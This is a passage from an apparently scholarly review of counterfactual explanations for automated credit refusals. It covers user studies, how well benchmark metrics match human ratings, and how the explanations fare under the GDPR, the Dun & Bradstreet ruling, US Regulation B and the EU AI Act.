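Interactive tools usually show people more than static ones do, so a benefit may come from the extra information and not from the interaction. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe. The 64 students, mostly from technical subjects, spent 30 minutes studying ten cases with features labelled only A to F. They could generate as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. The system's settings determined which features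 it altered more readily and which it left alone. One group had fixed settings, a second had settings that the system changed at random before each set, and a third controlled the settings with sliders.

The students then had to name the features that affected the outcome, predict the outcome for new cases and pick the change that would reverse a decision. While exploring, students with sliders excluded features more often, and those with random settings generated the most counterfactuals per case and spent the longest on each. Control of the settings did not change test scores, but students with sliders reported the most mental effort and frustration.

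With about 21 students in each group, the experiment could have missed anything short of a large difference, but it is evidence against the idea that sliders help beginners a great deal. Students who have never seen the model have no theory to test with sliders, as Kölmel and colleagues had suspected. They therefore expected the random settings to work best, but those didn't work best either.

This finding doesn't settle whether a refused applicant should have control, because the students had no personal information to give the system. An applicant who can't change her income knows that, but the lender doesn't, and a slider that excludes income lets her tell the lender.

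#### User feedback

Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, come closer to that situation. They adapted the Alien Zoo so that players had limited time to find leaves and could press a help button for a suggestion. The suggestions came from either DiCE or UFCE, a method that asks users which features they can change and within what ranges. Of 101 participants, 70 completed the experiment, 24 of them in a control group with no help button.

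Players with UFCE did better at the task than players with DiCE and reported more satisfaction and trust. They also relied on the suggestions significantly more. The study compared two search methods, one of which Suffian had helped to develop. Kölmel and colleagues describe it as a comparison of counterfactuals with and without feedback, but the design doesn't support that description, because DiCE also accepts ranges from the user and Suffian and colleagues set it up in a similar way.

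#### GAM Coach

GAM Coach, a tool that Zijie Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, lets users set the range of values a feature may take, mark how hard the feature would be to change, compare several plans and ask for new ones. The tool works for linear models and models that can be approximated linearly, and it assumes that features change independently of one another. Upadhyay and colleagues report that participants in the tool's user studies found it useful and usable and preferred personalised plans to the default ones.

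Those studies relied on people's opinions of the tool, so they don't show whether its users would get more loans or get them sooner. The internship task would be a natural test, because a participant could tell the tool that a course runs too late and ask for another plan. This might remove the conflict that made the fixed counterfactuals fail. Upadhyay and colleagues call GAM Coach a promising candidate for this kind of evaluation, but they also note Barocas and colleagues' concern that a lender may not want to answer that many questions about its model.

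The most relevant result so far comes from an experiment by Bove and colleagues (2023), cited by Kölmel and colleagues. People who explored several counterfactuals for a loan application understood more than people who saw one, both on a test and by their own account. Together with experiment 3 above, this is reasonable evidence for showing more than one counterfactual.

### Where preference and performance part

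Most of these experiments also asked people what they thought of the explanations. The table sets their answers beside what they achieved.

| Comparison | What people achieved | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals or nothing, harder alien diet | Packs grew only with counterfactuals | Helpfulness 3.7 against 1.8 out of 5 |
| Counterfactuals or nothing, easier alien diet | Larger packs with counterfactuals | Helpfulness 4.7 against 3.7 out of 5 |
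| Closest or plausible counterfactuals | Larger packs with the closest, in the last two rounds | Helpfulness 3.7 against 3.6 out of 5 |
| Counterfactual or causal explanation, alcohol limit | No reliable difference | Satisfaction 27.8 against 22.8, trust 26.2 against 20.2, out of 40 |
| One counterfactual or reason codes | Equal acceptance, later when the timetable clashed | 74% preferred the counterfactual |
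| Bar chart or reason codes | Equal acceptance, slightly later when the timetable clashed | 76% preferred the bar chart |
| Two counterfactuals or reason codes | More acceptances, later when the timetable clashed | 75% preferred the two counterfactuals |
| Sliders or fixed settings | Equal test scores | Higher self-reported understanding with fixed settings |

People's ratings of an explanation agree with their performance when it is compared with no explanation, but diverge when it is compared with another explanation, which is the comparison a designer needs. In each internship experiment, roughly three quarters of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes, by nearly the same margin whether the alternative had helped, harmed or made little difference.

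The way Upadhyay and colleagues asked the question partly explains why most participants chose counterfactuals. Before choosing, participants learned how many of their plans had succeeded in total, but not how many had succeeded with each kind of explanation. They then saw a rejected résumé with both explanations and no timetable. Only the timetable had made reason codes better, so the question left out the case against counterfactuals. People who chose counterfactuals praised their exact numbers and said they made the selection easier. The minority who preferred reason codes mentioned timing more often, and one wrote that the list "feels more like advice".

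I don't think better wording would remove the gap, though. An explicit recipe is easier to follow, and in the internship task people went wrong by following it without further thought. Reason codes were unpleasant because they took effort, but that effort probably also led people to notice the timetable.

Ratings can mislead in simpler ways too. In the first Alien Zoo experiment, the players who ended with the smallest possible pack rated their feedback 1.8 out of 5 for helping them but 3.6 for how useful it would be to others. They also reported understanding their feedback better than the counterfactual group did, at 4.1 against 3.7. That is reasonable, since their feedback only summarized their own choices, but a survey that asked only about understanding would have wrongly favored it over counterfactuals.

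The greater worry is that an explanation could raise trust without raising understanding. Warren and colleagues describe a 2021 study of a simulated diabetes app by van der Waa and colleagues. People who saw explanations of why the app recommended one dose instead of another said they understood the app better, but they predicted its advice no better than people without explanations, and they tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong. The problem was milder in the alcohol experiment, where the counterfactual group was more satisfied and trusting than the causal group, but not reliably more so than people who read only the outcome.

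### What crowd workers and invented tasks can show

An invented task is the right design for questions such as whether people can extract a rule from a set of counterfactuals. The researcher knows the correct rule, and because nobody has experience of alien diets or features called A to F, the researcher can't mistake prior beliefs for understanding.

The same control removes much of what makes recourse difficult. Participants in the internship experiments chose courses but didn't have to take them. Each course added one star and had no side effects, and the model stayed the same until the student reapplied. None of the experiments therefore tests the problems of the last two sections, such as a new job that resets years of employment or a lender that retrains its model. They show whether people can plan from an explanation under favorable conditions. The 78.5% acceptance rate is best read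 as a result for advice that was sure to work if followed.

Motivation also differs between these experiments and real decisions. In the internship task, the difference between a two-semester plan and a three-semester plan was four cents. Röber and colleagues paid £1.50 for a session of about 25 minutes, plus a chance of a £50 gift card, and Suffian and colleagues paid nothing. Someone who needs a loan has better reasons to look for an alternative, and can ask a friend or phone the lender.

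Upadhyay and colleagues accept that a positive result from such a task may not carry over to real decisions, but argue that a negative one proves the problem can occur. Real applicants have more circumstances that the model doesn't know about, so the difficulties should be worse outside the laboratory. I find this convincing as evidence that people can follow a counterfactual too literally, even when the instructions and the bonus both tell them to look for something faster. It doesn't establish how often real applicants would do so, because they also have more at stake and more help available, which should make the mistake less common. The size of the effect also depends on the experiment's timetables, which left only one fast route out of seven.

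The samples are also more attentive than the public. Upadhyay and colleagues dropped 18 of 118, 25 of 125 and 28 of 130 people for failing attention checks. Kölmel and colleagues excluded six students who, after a tutorial, incorrectly answered at least one question about what a counterfactual is or how the application worked. These exclusions are normal, and they make it easier to see how an explanation affects people who read it. But lenders also send letters to people who skim them, and an explanation that works only for careful readers would look more effective in these experiments than it would be in use.

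## Whether benchmark scores predict what people prefer

The experiments in the last section mostly compared one kind of explanation with another, such as counterfactuals with reason codes. A developer who has already settled on counterfactuals usually chooses between methods by comparing scores, which makes sense only if people also prefer the explanations with better scores. A few studies have checked this by scoring a set of counterfactuals and asking people to judge the same ones. These studies measure opinions and stated choices, which can differ from what people achieve with an explanation.

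### Seven scores and 167 raters

The most direct check is *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, which used the CEGP counterfactuals described in the section on benchmarks. Liedeker and colleagues picked 85 of the valid ones, 30 about mushrooms, 30 about obesity levels and 25 about heart disease. They grouped counterfactuals with similar scores and drew from every group so that the sample would reflect the range of CEGP's scores. Each of 167 online participants rated twelve explanations, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five answers into one quality rating because they agreed so closely.

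They then computed seven scores. Four appeared earlier: the number of changed features, the distance, the average distance to the nearest training cases, and the agreement between two classifiers. *Diversity* measures how unrelated the changed features are. *Completeness* measures how much of the importance of the model's top five features belongs to features the counterfactual changes. The *trust score* is the ratio of two distances. If the changed input lies 0.2 on average from its three nearest cases in the predicted class, and 0.5 from the three nearest in the closest other class, its trust score is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

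| Explanations | Scores related to the ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 85 | Trust score | 0.307 |
| Mushrooms | Number of changes, distance, distance to training cases, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity levels | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | None | Not significant |

A correlation of 0.307 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ratings, and the other six scores had overall correlations between -0.1 and 0.1. The overall correlations are weak partly because stronger relationships within individual datasets cancel out. Diversity, for example, correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. A developer who tuned a method to raise diversity because it helped on the obesity dataset would probably have made the ratings worse on the mushroom dataset.

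The direction of the correlations in each dataset is less clear. Participants answered from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), so a low number is a good rating, and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing the scale. They interpret the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if high numbers are good. But their reported averages suggest that low numbers are good. Understandability has the lowest average of the five, at 1.87, and people probably did not find short tables with highlighted changes hard to understand. If the correlations use the same numbers, people preferred larger changes for mushrooms, and explanations with a higher trust score got worse ratings. The correlations are equally strong either way, but the trust score is not a safe substitute for people's opinions until their direction is clear.

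#### Combining the scores

Benchmarks usually report several scores side by side, on the assumption that together they give a fuller picture. Liedeker and colleagues tested this by trying to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven scores. They used five types of model, including linear regression and random forests, and cross-validation, holding out a different fifth of the explanations each time. They measured success with

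R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors from always guessing the average).

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that always guesses the average, and negative for one that does worse than that. For example, if three test explanations have ratings of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, guessing 2.2 each time gives squared errors of 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08. A model that predicts 2.3, 2.1 and 2.2 has squared errors of 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.14, so its R² is 1 − 0.14/0.08 = −0.75.

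Linear regression had an average R² of −1.253, so its squared errors were more than twice as large as those from guessing the average. Random forests did best, at −0.474. The most favourable published case was satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where R² was positive for 95 of the 127 combinations of scores but averaged only 0.067. The best combination, of three scores, reached 0.33, which is probably too high because it is the highest of 127 attempts on 25 explanations. Predictions got worse with more than three or four scores.

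#### How much a weak result can prove

The negative values could result from too little data, so they don't show that the scores contain no information. With 25 explanations, each round of cross-validation fits a model to 20 cases, and a linear regression on all seven scores has to estimate eight numbers from them. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 within a dataset, or an R² of 0.4. To detect an R² of 0.15, they would have needed about 89 explanations per dataset. They reasonably argue that a score good enough to replace human judgement would show a large effect, but they could easily have missed smaller relationships.

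The average quality ratings also varied little between explanations, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a four-point scale, and individual raters often disagreed. If one person's rating typically differs from the true average by 0.7, the average of 24 ratings is still off by about 0.14. Even a benchmark score that perfectly matched the true averages would then correlate with the ratings at only about 0.75. This noise can't explain correlations below 0.1, but it does make moderate ones look weaker than they are.

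All 85 counterfactuals also came from one method, CEGP, so they probably resemble one another more than counterfactuals from the different methods in a benchmark do. The study therefore shows only that the scores are poor at telling good explanations from bad ones within one method's output. They might still distinguish a method that changes two features from one that changes twenty.

### Distance and willingness to act

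Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested a much wider range of distances and gave people advice based on their own circumstances. They recruited 362 employed people in Japan who wanted a car loan and had no other loans. Each submitted a profile with 16 features, such as education, position, years of service and English test score. Two weeks later, each learned that a fictional lender had refused the application and saw five pieces of advice, based on comparisons with real people in a pool of 4,057 profiles. One piece changed as few features as possible, one had the smallest total distance, and the other three were picked at random.

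Participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and on whether they would carry it out. Tominaga and colleagues removed 72 pieces that participants said included an impossible change, leaving 1,738.

Neither the number of changes nor the distance was reliably related to whether people accepted the explanation. Some participants found small changes unconvincing. One, told to move from a junior college education to a university degree, asked "That's it?" and rated the explanation 2. Another learned that an approved applicant differed in ten ways, including being a company president, and rated the explanation 7 because the careers were so different.

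Willingness to act did depend on distance. It was highest for the smallest changes and fell as the changes grew, until further increases made no clear difference. People liked advice they could start on immediately, such as working slightly longer hours. A small change is therefore good advice but may be a weak explanation, which is a problem for any method that tries to provide both.

The study's design complicates the result about acceptance. The fictional lender refused any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, and every participant had asked for a third. Tominaga and colleagues chose comparison profiles from people with enough income, but left income out of the advice so that participants would judge other changes. The advice therefore never mentioned the real reason for refusal, and participants who doubted that two more hours of remote work a day would get them a loan were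 right. In a real case, a small change might be the true explanation, and people might accept it more readily.

### Why one set of weights fails

Plain distance treats a step in one feature as equal to a step of the same relative size in any other. An obvious repair is to give harder changes a larger weight:

weighted distance = sum over features of wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ.

In the loan example, suppose incomes span a range of $200,000. The $28,000 pay rise then counts as 0.14 and the 35-point cut in card utilisation as 0.35, so the pay rise looks easier. If a lender gives income three times the weight, the pay rise counts as 0.42 and repaying the debt becomes the better advice. That suits the applicant in the example but not someone who already has an offer of a better-paid job.

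*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* shows how much these judgements vary. Choudhury and colleagues made up 100,000 loan applications with five features (income, credit score, loan amount, education and type of employer) and trained a decision tree on them. In a pilot, 20 crowd workers each chose between two ways to get approval for each of 20 refused applications. One option had the smaller unweighted distance, and the other had the smaller weighted distance, using weights the researchers had set themselves.

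Participants compared pairs of options for which plain distance and the researchers' weighted distance favored different choices. They chose the option with the smaller plain distance in 63.81% of cases and the one with the smaller weighted distance in 36.29%. Because every pair involved such a disagreement, the first figure is not the general rate at which proximity matches preferences, and it would probably be different for ordinary pairs. Participants chose the option with fewer changes in about 69% of cases.

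The researchers' weights failed because participants disagreed with them and with each other. One participant ranked credit score as the second easiest feature to change, after the loan amount, and another ranked it as the hardest, so no single set of weights can suit both. Choudhury and colleagues next tried a ranking based on the pilot participants' answers, but most people in the later, larger study agreed with it in only 40% to 60% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

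#### Learning each person's weights

In the larger study, 41 people each took part in two video interviews of about an hour. In the first, they made 25 choices between pairs of options. From these choices, Choudhury and colleagues estimated a strength β for each feature using the Bradley–Terry model, in which

probability of preferring to change i over j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

If someone's β is 1 for the loan amount and −1 for education, the model predicts that they would rather change the loan amount than their education 88% of the time. Each feature's weight is −β, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

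In the second interview, participants chose between an option with the smaller plain distance and one with the smaller distance under their own weights. They picked the personalised option 80.2% of the time on average, and only two of the 41 picked it in fewer than half of their cases. This is the strongest evidence for any computed score in these studies, but the group was small and recruited mainly through a university, and the choices were hypothetical.

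The interviewers also increased the size of a chosen change in steps until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both. Participants could explain their limits. One could not imagine an income increase above 20% without changing jobs. Another would not aim for a credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Precise targets did not put participants off, and they chose rounded figures only about half the time.

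Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a two-stage model. It first drops any option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the remaining option with the smallest personal weighted distance. It predicted 27 of 32 choices, or 84%, though the researchers acknowledge that they built the model from the same study. The result also evaluates only the second stage, because both options were within the person's limits in all 32 cases. Those were all that remained of 369 cases, and with so few, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%.

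Unweighted distance predicted people's preferences better than weights the researchers guessed, and personal weights predicted them better still, so a lender that guesses the weights may do worse than one that uses none. Learning an applicant's weights would probably take less than an hour of her time. She could state her limits directly, and a few comparisons might be enough to show which changes she finds hardest.

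### Preferred methods and human-made counterfactuals

In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) showed people suggestions from two methods. The method by Wachter and colleagues looks for the closest counterfactual. CARE, a newer method, also accounts for similarity to real cases, consistency between features and which features can change. Of 135 participants, 113 preferred CARE.

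The comparison favoured CARE in ways that had little to do with its extra objectives. CARE gave five suggestions and the Wachter method one, and everyone saw CARE first. CARE's advantage was clear on a dataset of student grades, where the Wachter method often suggested becoming younger. On Adult, where the Wachter method often suggested becoming older, the ratings differed reliably only on the two questions about the number and variety of suggestions, and participants found the two methods' advice about equally realistic. Much of CARE's lead may therefore reflect a preference for several options and a dislike of impossible ones, neither of which proximity scores measure.

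*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an experiment in which people made the counterfactuals themselves. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and took 50 that it had misread, such as a 5 that it labelled as a 3. They asked 42 computer science students to edit each image so that the network would label it correctly, and told half of them to make the smallest changes possible. They then ran four counterfactual methods on the same images.

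People, including the students told to change as little as possible, made larger changes than three of the four methods. The methods typically altered a few scattered pixels, while people completed the digit so that it looked like a proper 5. In a pilot with five people and 30 sketches, participants added rotor blades to a helicopter the program had labelled a mushroom.

The researchers compared each method's image with the average of all the human edits. Averaging can't explain the larger changes, because the average of several edits is never farther from the original than the individual edits are on average. But it may have made the human images look more typical than any one person's drawing.

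A benchmark could rank the human-edited digits first or behind a machine's, depending on which plausibility score it used. The network's confidence was 0.94 for the human edits and 0.33 for those from Revise, a method that generates new images. On a version of the local outlier factor in which higher is better, Revise scored 0.32 and the human edits scored 0.06.

The image task is also a poor model for recourse, because completing a 5 takes just one more pen stroke, whereas each extra change takes an applicant more effort or money. Still, the study suggests that people who want to understand a mistake prefer a clear example of the right answer to a borderline one.

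### Ratings that predict other ratings

People's overall opinions of counterfactuals follow patterns, even though computed scores rarely predict them. Domnich and colleagues collected ratings of 30 counterfactuals from 206 people, using outputs of existing methods that they had partly edited to cover a wide range of quality. In one, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education is told that she needs a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Participants rated overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, including feasibility and trust. Trust here means believing that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome, and is unrelated to the trust score above.

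In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used linear regression to predict satisfaction from the other seven ratings, with an R² of 0.72 on held-out scenarios. Each additional point of feasibility or trust, on a six-point scale, was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction. Completeness came next, at 0.17. Without feasibility and trust, R² fell to 0.58.

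This result contrasts sharply with the negative values that Liedeker and colleagues found, but this test was easier. The same person gave all eight ratings, and someone who dislikes an explanation tends to mark it down on everything. A statistical analysis found that most of the rated qualities reflected one general impression. The scenarios also included obviously bad advice, so average satisfaction ranged from 1.4 to 5.2, which left much more variation to predict.

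Even so, the result shows that benchmark scores miss something important when they leave out feasibility, since people's sense of it is one of the two strongest predictors of their satisfaction.

Domnich and colleagues also report that groups of participants with different rating habits differed in medical background and machine learning experience. They tested six characteristics, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for six tests, so this is only weak evidence that experts judge differently.

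### Language models as stand-ins for raters

A language model might supply people's judgements if collecting them for every new method costs too much. Domnich and colleagues asked language models to rate each counterfactual low, medium or high on each quality. They compared the answers with the average human rating, converted to the same three levels. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

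| Test | Best untuned model | Best model after training on human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Known scenarios, unseen combinations of scenario and quality | 63% | 85% |
| Unseen scenarios | 59% | 81% |

The second row is the fairer test, because in the first a model could learn from training that people found a scenario infeasible and infer that they were also dissatisfied with it. After training, the best model never confused low with high, but its accuracy on unseen scenarios varied widely between qualities. It scored 100% on understandability, which hardly varied, and 88% on satisfaction. On the two qualities that mattered most to people, it scored 67% for feasibility and 50% for trust, and the trust score was no better than before training. The test had only six unseen scenarios, so 50% means three out of six.

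Domnich and colleagues also trained a model to imitate each of four individual participants. It matched three of them about 90% of the time and the fourth only 66%.

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated Celar and Byrne's study comparing counterfactual and causal explanations, with seven language models in place of the human participants. The best models reproduced six of the original study's nine statistical results, which covered helpfulness, predictions and confidence. All seven did best on predictions and worst on confidence. The results also depended on choices that a researcher would have to make without knowing the right answer, such as whether the model remembers its earlier responses and whether to average several runs. A larger version of one model did worse than a smaller one. The original experiment may also have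 been in the models' training data, in which case some of the agreement would be recall.

These models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably match human ratings more closely. That would help with some tasks, such as screening counterfactuals before researchers show them to people. A model that flags advice to become younger, or to give up a telephone, as absurd could check thousands of counterfactuals for faults that distance and sparsity measures do not detect.

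Relying on simulated ratings alone is risky. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that language models can complement human participants but cannot replace them, and notes that a company already advertises user research without users. A simulated rater predicts what an average person would say about an explanation. The experiments in which people acted on explanations showed that people can prefer ones that don't help them more, so even a perfect simulation would reproduce that mistake. A simulated rater also can't know a particular applicant's circumstances. Domnich and colleagues warn that developers could end up tuning explanations to please the model. Papers would then report what look like human judgements without having asked anyone, which would hide the gap between benchmark scores and people's preferences.

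### Which scores carry a signal

Distance and the number of changes help predict what people prefer when they are deciding what to do about a refused loan, mostly when the values are small. They are more useful for setting a limit than for ranking methods. If two methods both ask for a dozen changes, the one with the slightly smaller distance is probably no more likely to persuade anyone to act. Distance is a poor predictor of whether people accept the explanation for a refusal, and for misclassified images people chose larger changes than the methods did. Weighting distance by how hard each change is for the person improves it considerably, but benchmark datasets lack that information. Plausibility scores have no consistent relationship with people's opinions in any of these studies.

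People can't judge validity or robustness by reading an explanation. In the car loan experiment, some participants gave high marks to long lists of changes that left out the only feature that counted. So a lender still has to run the model to find out whether its advice would work.

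## What the law requires and whether a counterfactual meets it

A legal duty is probably the strongest reason for a lender to send a counterfactual it has computed. When Wachter and colleagues proposed the method with the GDPR in mind, lawyers disagreed about whether the regulation gave people a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since ruled that it does, and one sentence of its judgment describes something very close to a counterfactual.

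### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the loan example would fall under these rules.

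Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The dispute lasted so long because only the preamble mentions an explanation, and a preamble guides interpretation but does not create rights.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman called CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019, but the agency added nothing, and CK had to sue again to enforce the ruling. An expert advising the second court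 thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It rejected both a complex formula and a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used. The Court added that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court "could" find it enough to tell her how much a variation in her data would have changed the result.

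That sentence is weaker than some summaries of it. It leaves the decision to the national court and describes one acceptable form of explanation among others. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, quote it without the "could", which makes it read like a rule. The original sentence also doesn't require the explanation to give the smallest change, or a change the person could make. The lender in the loan example might comply by telling the applicant that she fell 1.4 points short and that every 10 points of card utilisation lowered her score by 0.4.

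According to the CJEU, the right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can express their view of a decision and contest it. Recourse methods have a different aim, which is to help people succeed next time. The expert's examples of the data behind CK's score were her date of birth, address and sex. Good recourse methods hold age and sex fixed, so they could not show her whether either had counted against her, although that might be her best ground for a challenge.

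Huang and Grote object that the closest counterfactual may give no hint of an error in the file. A partial answer is the CJEU's point that a separate part of Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data, which lets them check it. An applicant whose file wrongly shows a utilisation of 60% could find the mistake that way, but only if she thinks to ask for the copy.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the information it says is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The court also held that Austria can't deny access, as a general rule, whenever access would compromise a business secret.

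Counterfactuals have an advantage here, because they reveal only the model's behaviour around one person. Langenbucher and Bauer think it is typically impossible to reconstruct a model's full logic from such explanations. Whether they are right depends on the model and on how many counterfactuals a person gets. In the loan example, the three single changes (an income of $68,000, a utilisation of 25%, or 16 years in the job) are three points on the boundary between refusal and approval. Anyone who knows that the score is a weighted sum of these three features can work out the exact boundary from those points and predict every decision. One letter would reveal far less about a model with dozens of features and no simple form.

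### The argument over whether a counterfactual is enough

In *Right to explanation*, Radtke interprets the judgment as accepting counterfactuals as an adequate response to opaque models, and expects them to be useful beyond CK's case. A counterfactual is short, needs no technical knowledge and concerns the person's own decision, which matches the CJEU's demand for a concise and intelligible explanation. Radtke also suggests that organisations could offer limited access to the decision-making tool, much as Huang and Grote propose.

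Langenbucher and Bauer accept that counterfactuals fit the judgment but object to the company choosing them. A model usually has many valid counterfactuals for one person, and only the company can compute them, so it can pick those that make its decision look reasonable. Suppose the loan model also used postcode, and a move to a richer district would have reversed the refusal. The lender could mention the $68,000 income and leave out the postcode. Its explanation would be true, but nobody outside the company could tell what was missing. Langenbucher and Bauer propose a neutral body, probably a public one, with access to the model to produce standardised explanations on request.

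Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, goes further and argues that explanations chosen by the company can placate people without helping them to contest anything. He points out that researchers can produce contradictory explanations of the same model, and concludes that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. That seems too strong a reading of the judgment, since the CJEU requires an account of what the company "actually applied" and told Dun & Bradstreet to explain the real result. But the court hearing CK's case also asked whether she must be able to check that the explanation was true. The CJEU answered by referring to her right to check her personal data, which doesn't let her check Dun & Bradstreet's account of its method.

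Accuracy is less of a problem for counterfactuals than for the approximations that most worry Metikoš. SHAP and LIME can give conflicting importance scores, with no obvious way to decide between them. But an inspector could check whether an income of $68,000 would have been enough by running the model once. Selection is therefore the more serious objection, because checking each statement would not reveal it.

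Metikoš also expects companies to use the trade secret procedure to delay, because the authorities that must do the weighing are already overloaded. CK's case supports him, since more than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the Austrian court still had to apply it. He would prefer that companies use models simple enough to explain directly in high-stakes decisions. Mike (2026) more moderately concludes that explanation methods are legally necessary for contesting a decision but insufficient without safeguards such as genuine human oversight.

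### Reason codes in US credit law

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out how. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Stating that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not sufficient.

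Lenders meet this duty with reason codes. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, does not require a specific number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not omit a principal one. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

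The interpretation allows several ways of choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and another uses the average among all applicants. The table applies both to the loan example, using invented averages.

| Feature | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
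|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Card utilisation | −2.4 | −1.8 | 0.6 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| Years in job | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first comparison puts utilisation at the top of her letter and the second puts income there. Both are lawful, so lenders that use reason codes also have some freedom over what an applicant sees first. She would not learn from either letter that repaying $3,500 was enough. She might still use the list to plan around her own circumstances, as participants in the internship experiments did, if she can change the factors on it.

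#### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) warned lenders that using a complex algorithm, such as a machine learning model, did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) told lenders not to tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if it didn't reflect their real reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents withdrawn, by the count of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) reports that the bureau described the step as "not necessarily final".

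The withdrawal of the circulars did not remove the duties they interpreted, which come from the Act and Regulation B. The official interpretation still requires lenders to give accurate reasons, even when the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. Under an appendix to the regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, ticking the closest item on the form is still not enough. Without the circulars' plain statement that complexity is no defence, applicants' lawyers now have to argue the point from the older texts.

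### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second European right, which lets a person ask the organisation using a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". The trade body Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns solely automated decisions, Article 86 covers decisions based on a system's output, so it should still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision.

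Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Radtke concludes that, after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, it adds little beyond requiring an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure. Metikoš hopes it will add more, since the CJEU has not yet interpreted it and could read it as requiring models that people can understand directly.

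It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the amendment doesn't mention it, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no system meets the definition until those rules apply.

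Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already in service before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank that keeps its present scoring system could therefore stay outside Article 86 for years. Much will depend on whether regular retraining counts as a significant design change, which the amendment doesn't specifically address. For now, an applicant in the EU has a much stronger claim under the GDPR.

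### The loan example under each rule

The table compares three letters the lender could send the applicant. The verdicts are interpretations of the texts above, since no court has ruled on such letters.

| Rule | Closest counterfactual: income of $68,000 | All three single changes | Reason codes: utilisation, income, years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Shows how one variation changes the result, but not which other data counted | Probably satisfies it | Probably falls short, because it doesn't show how the data led to the result |
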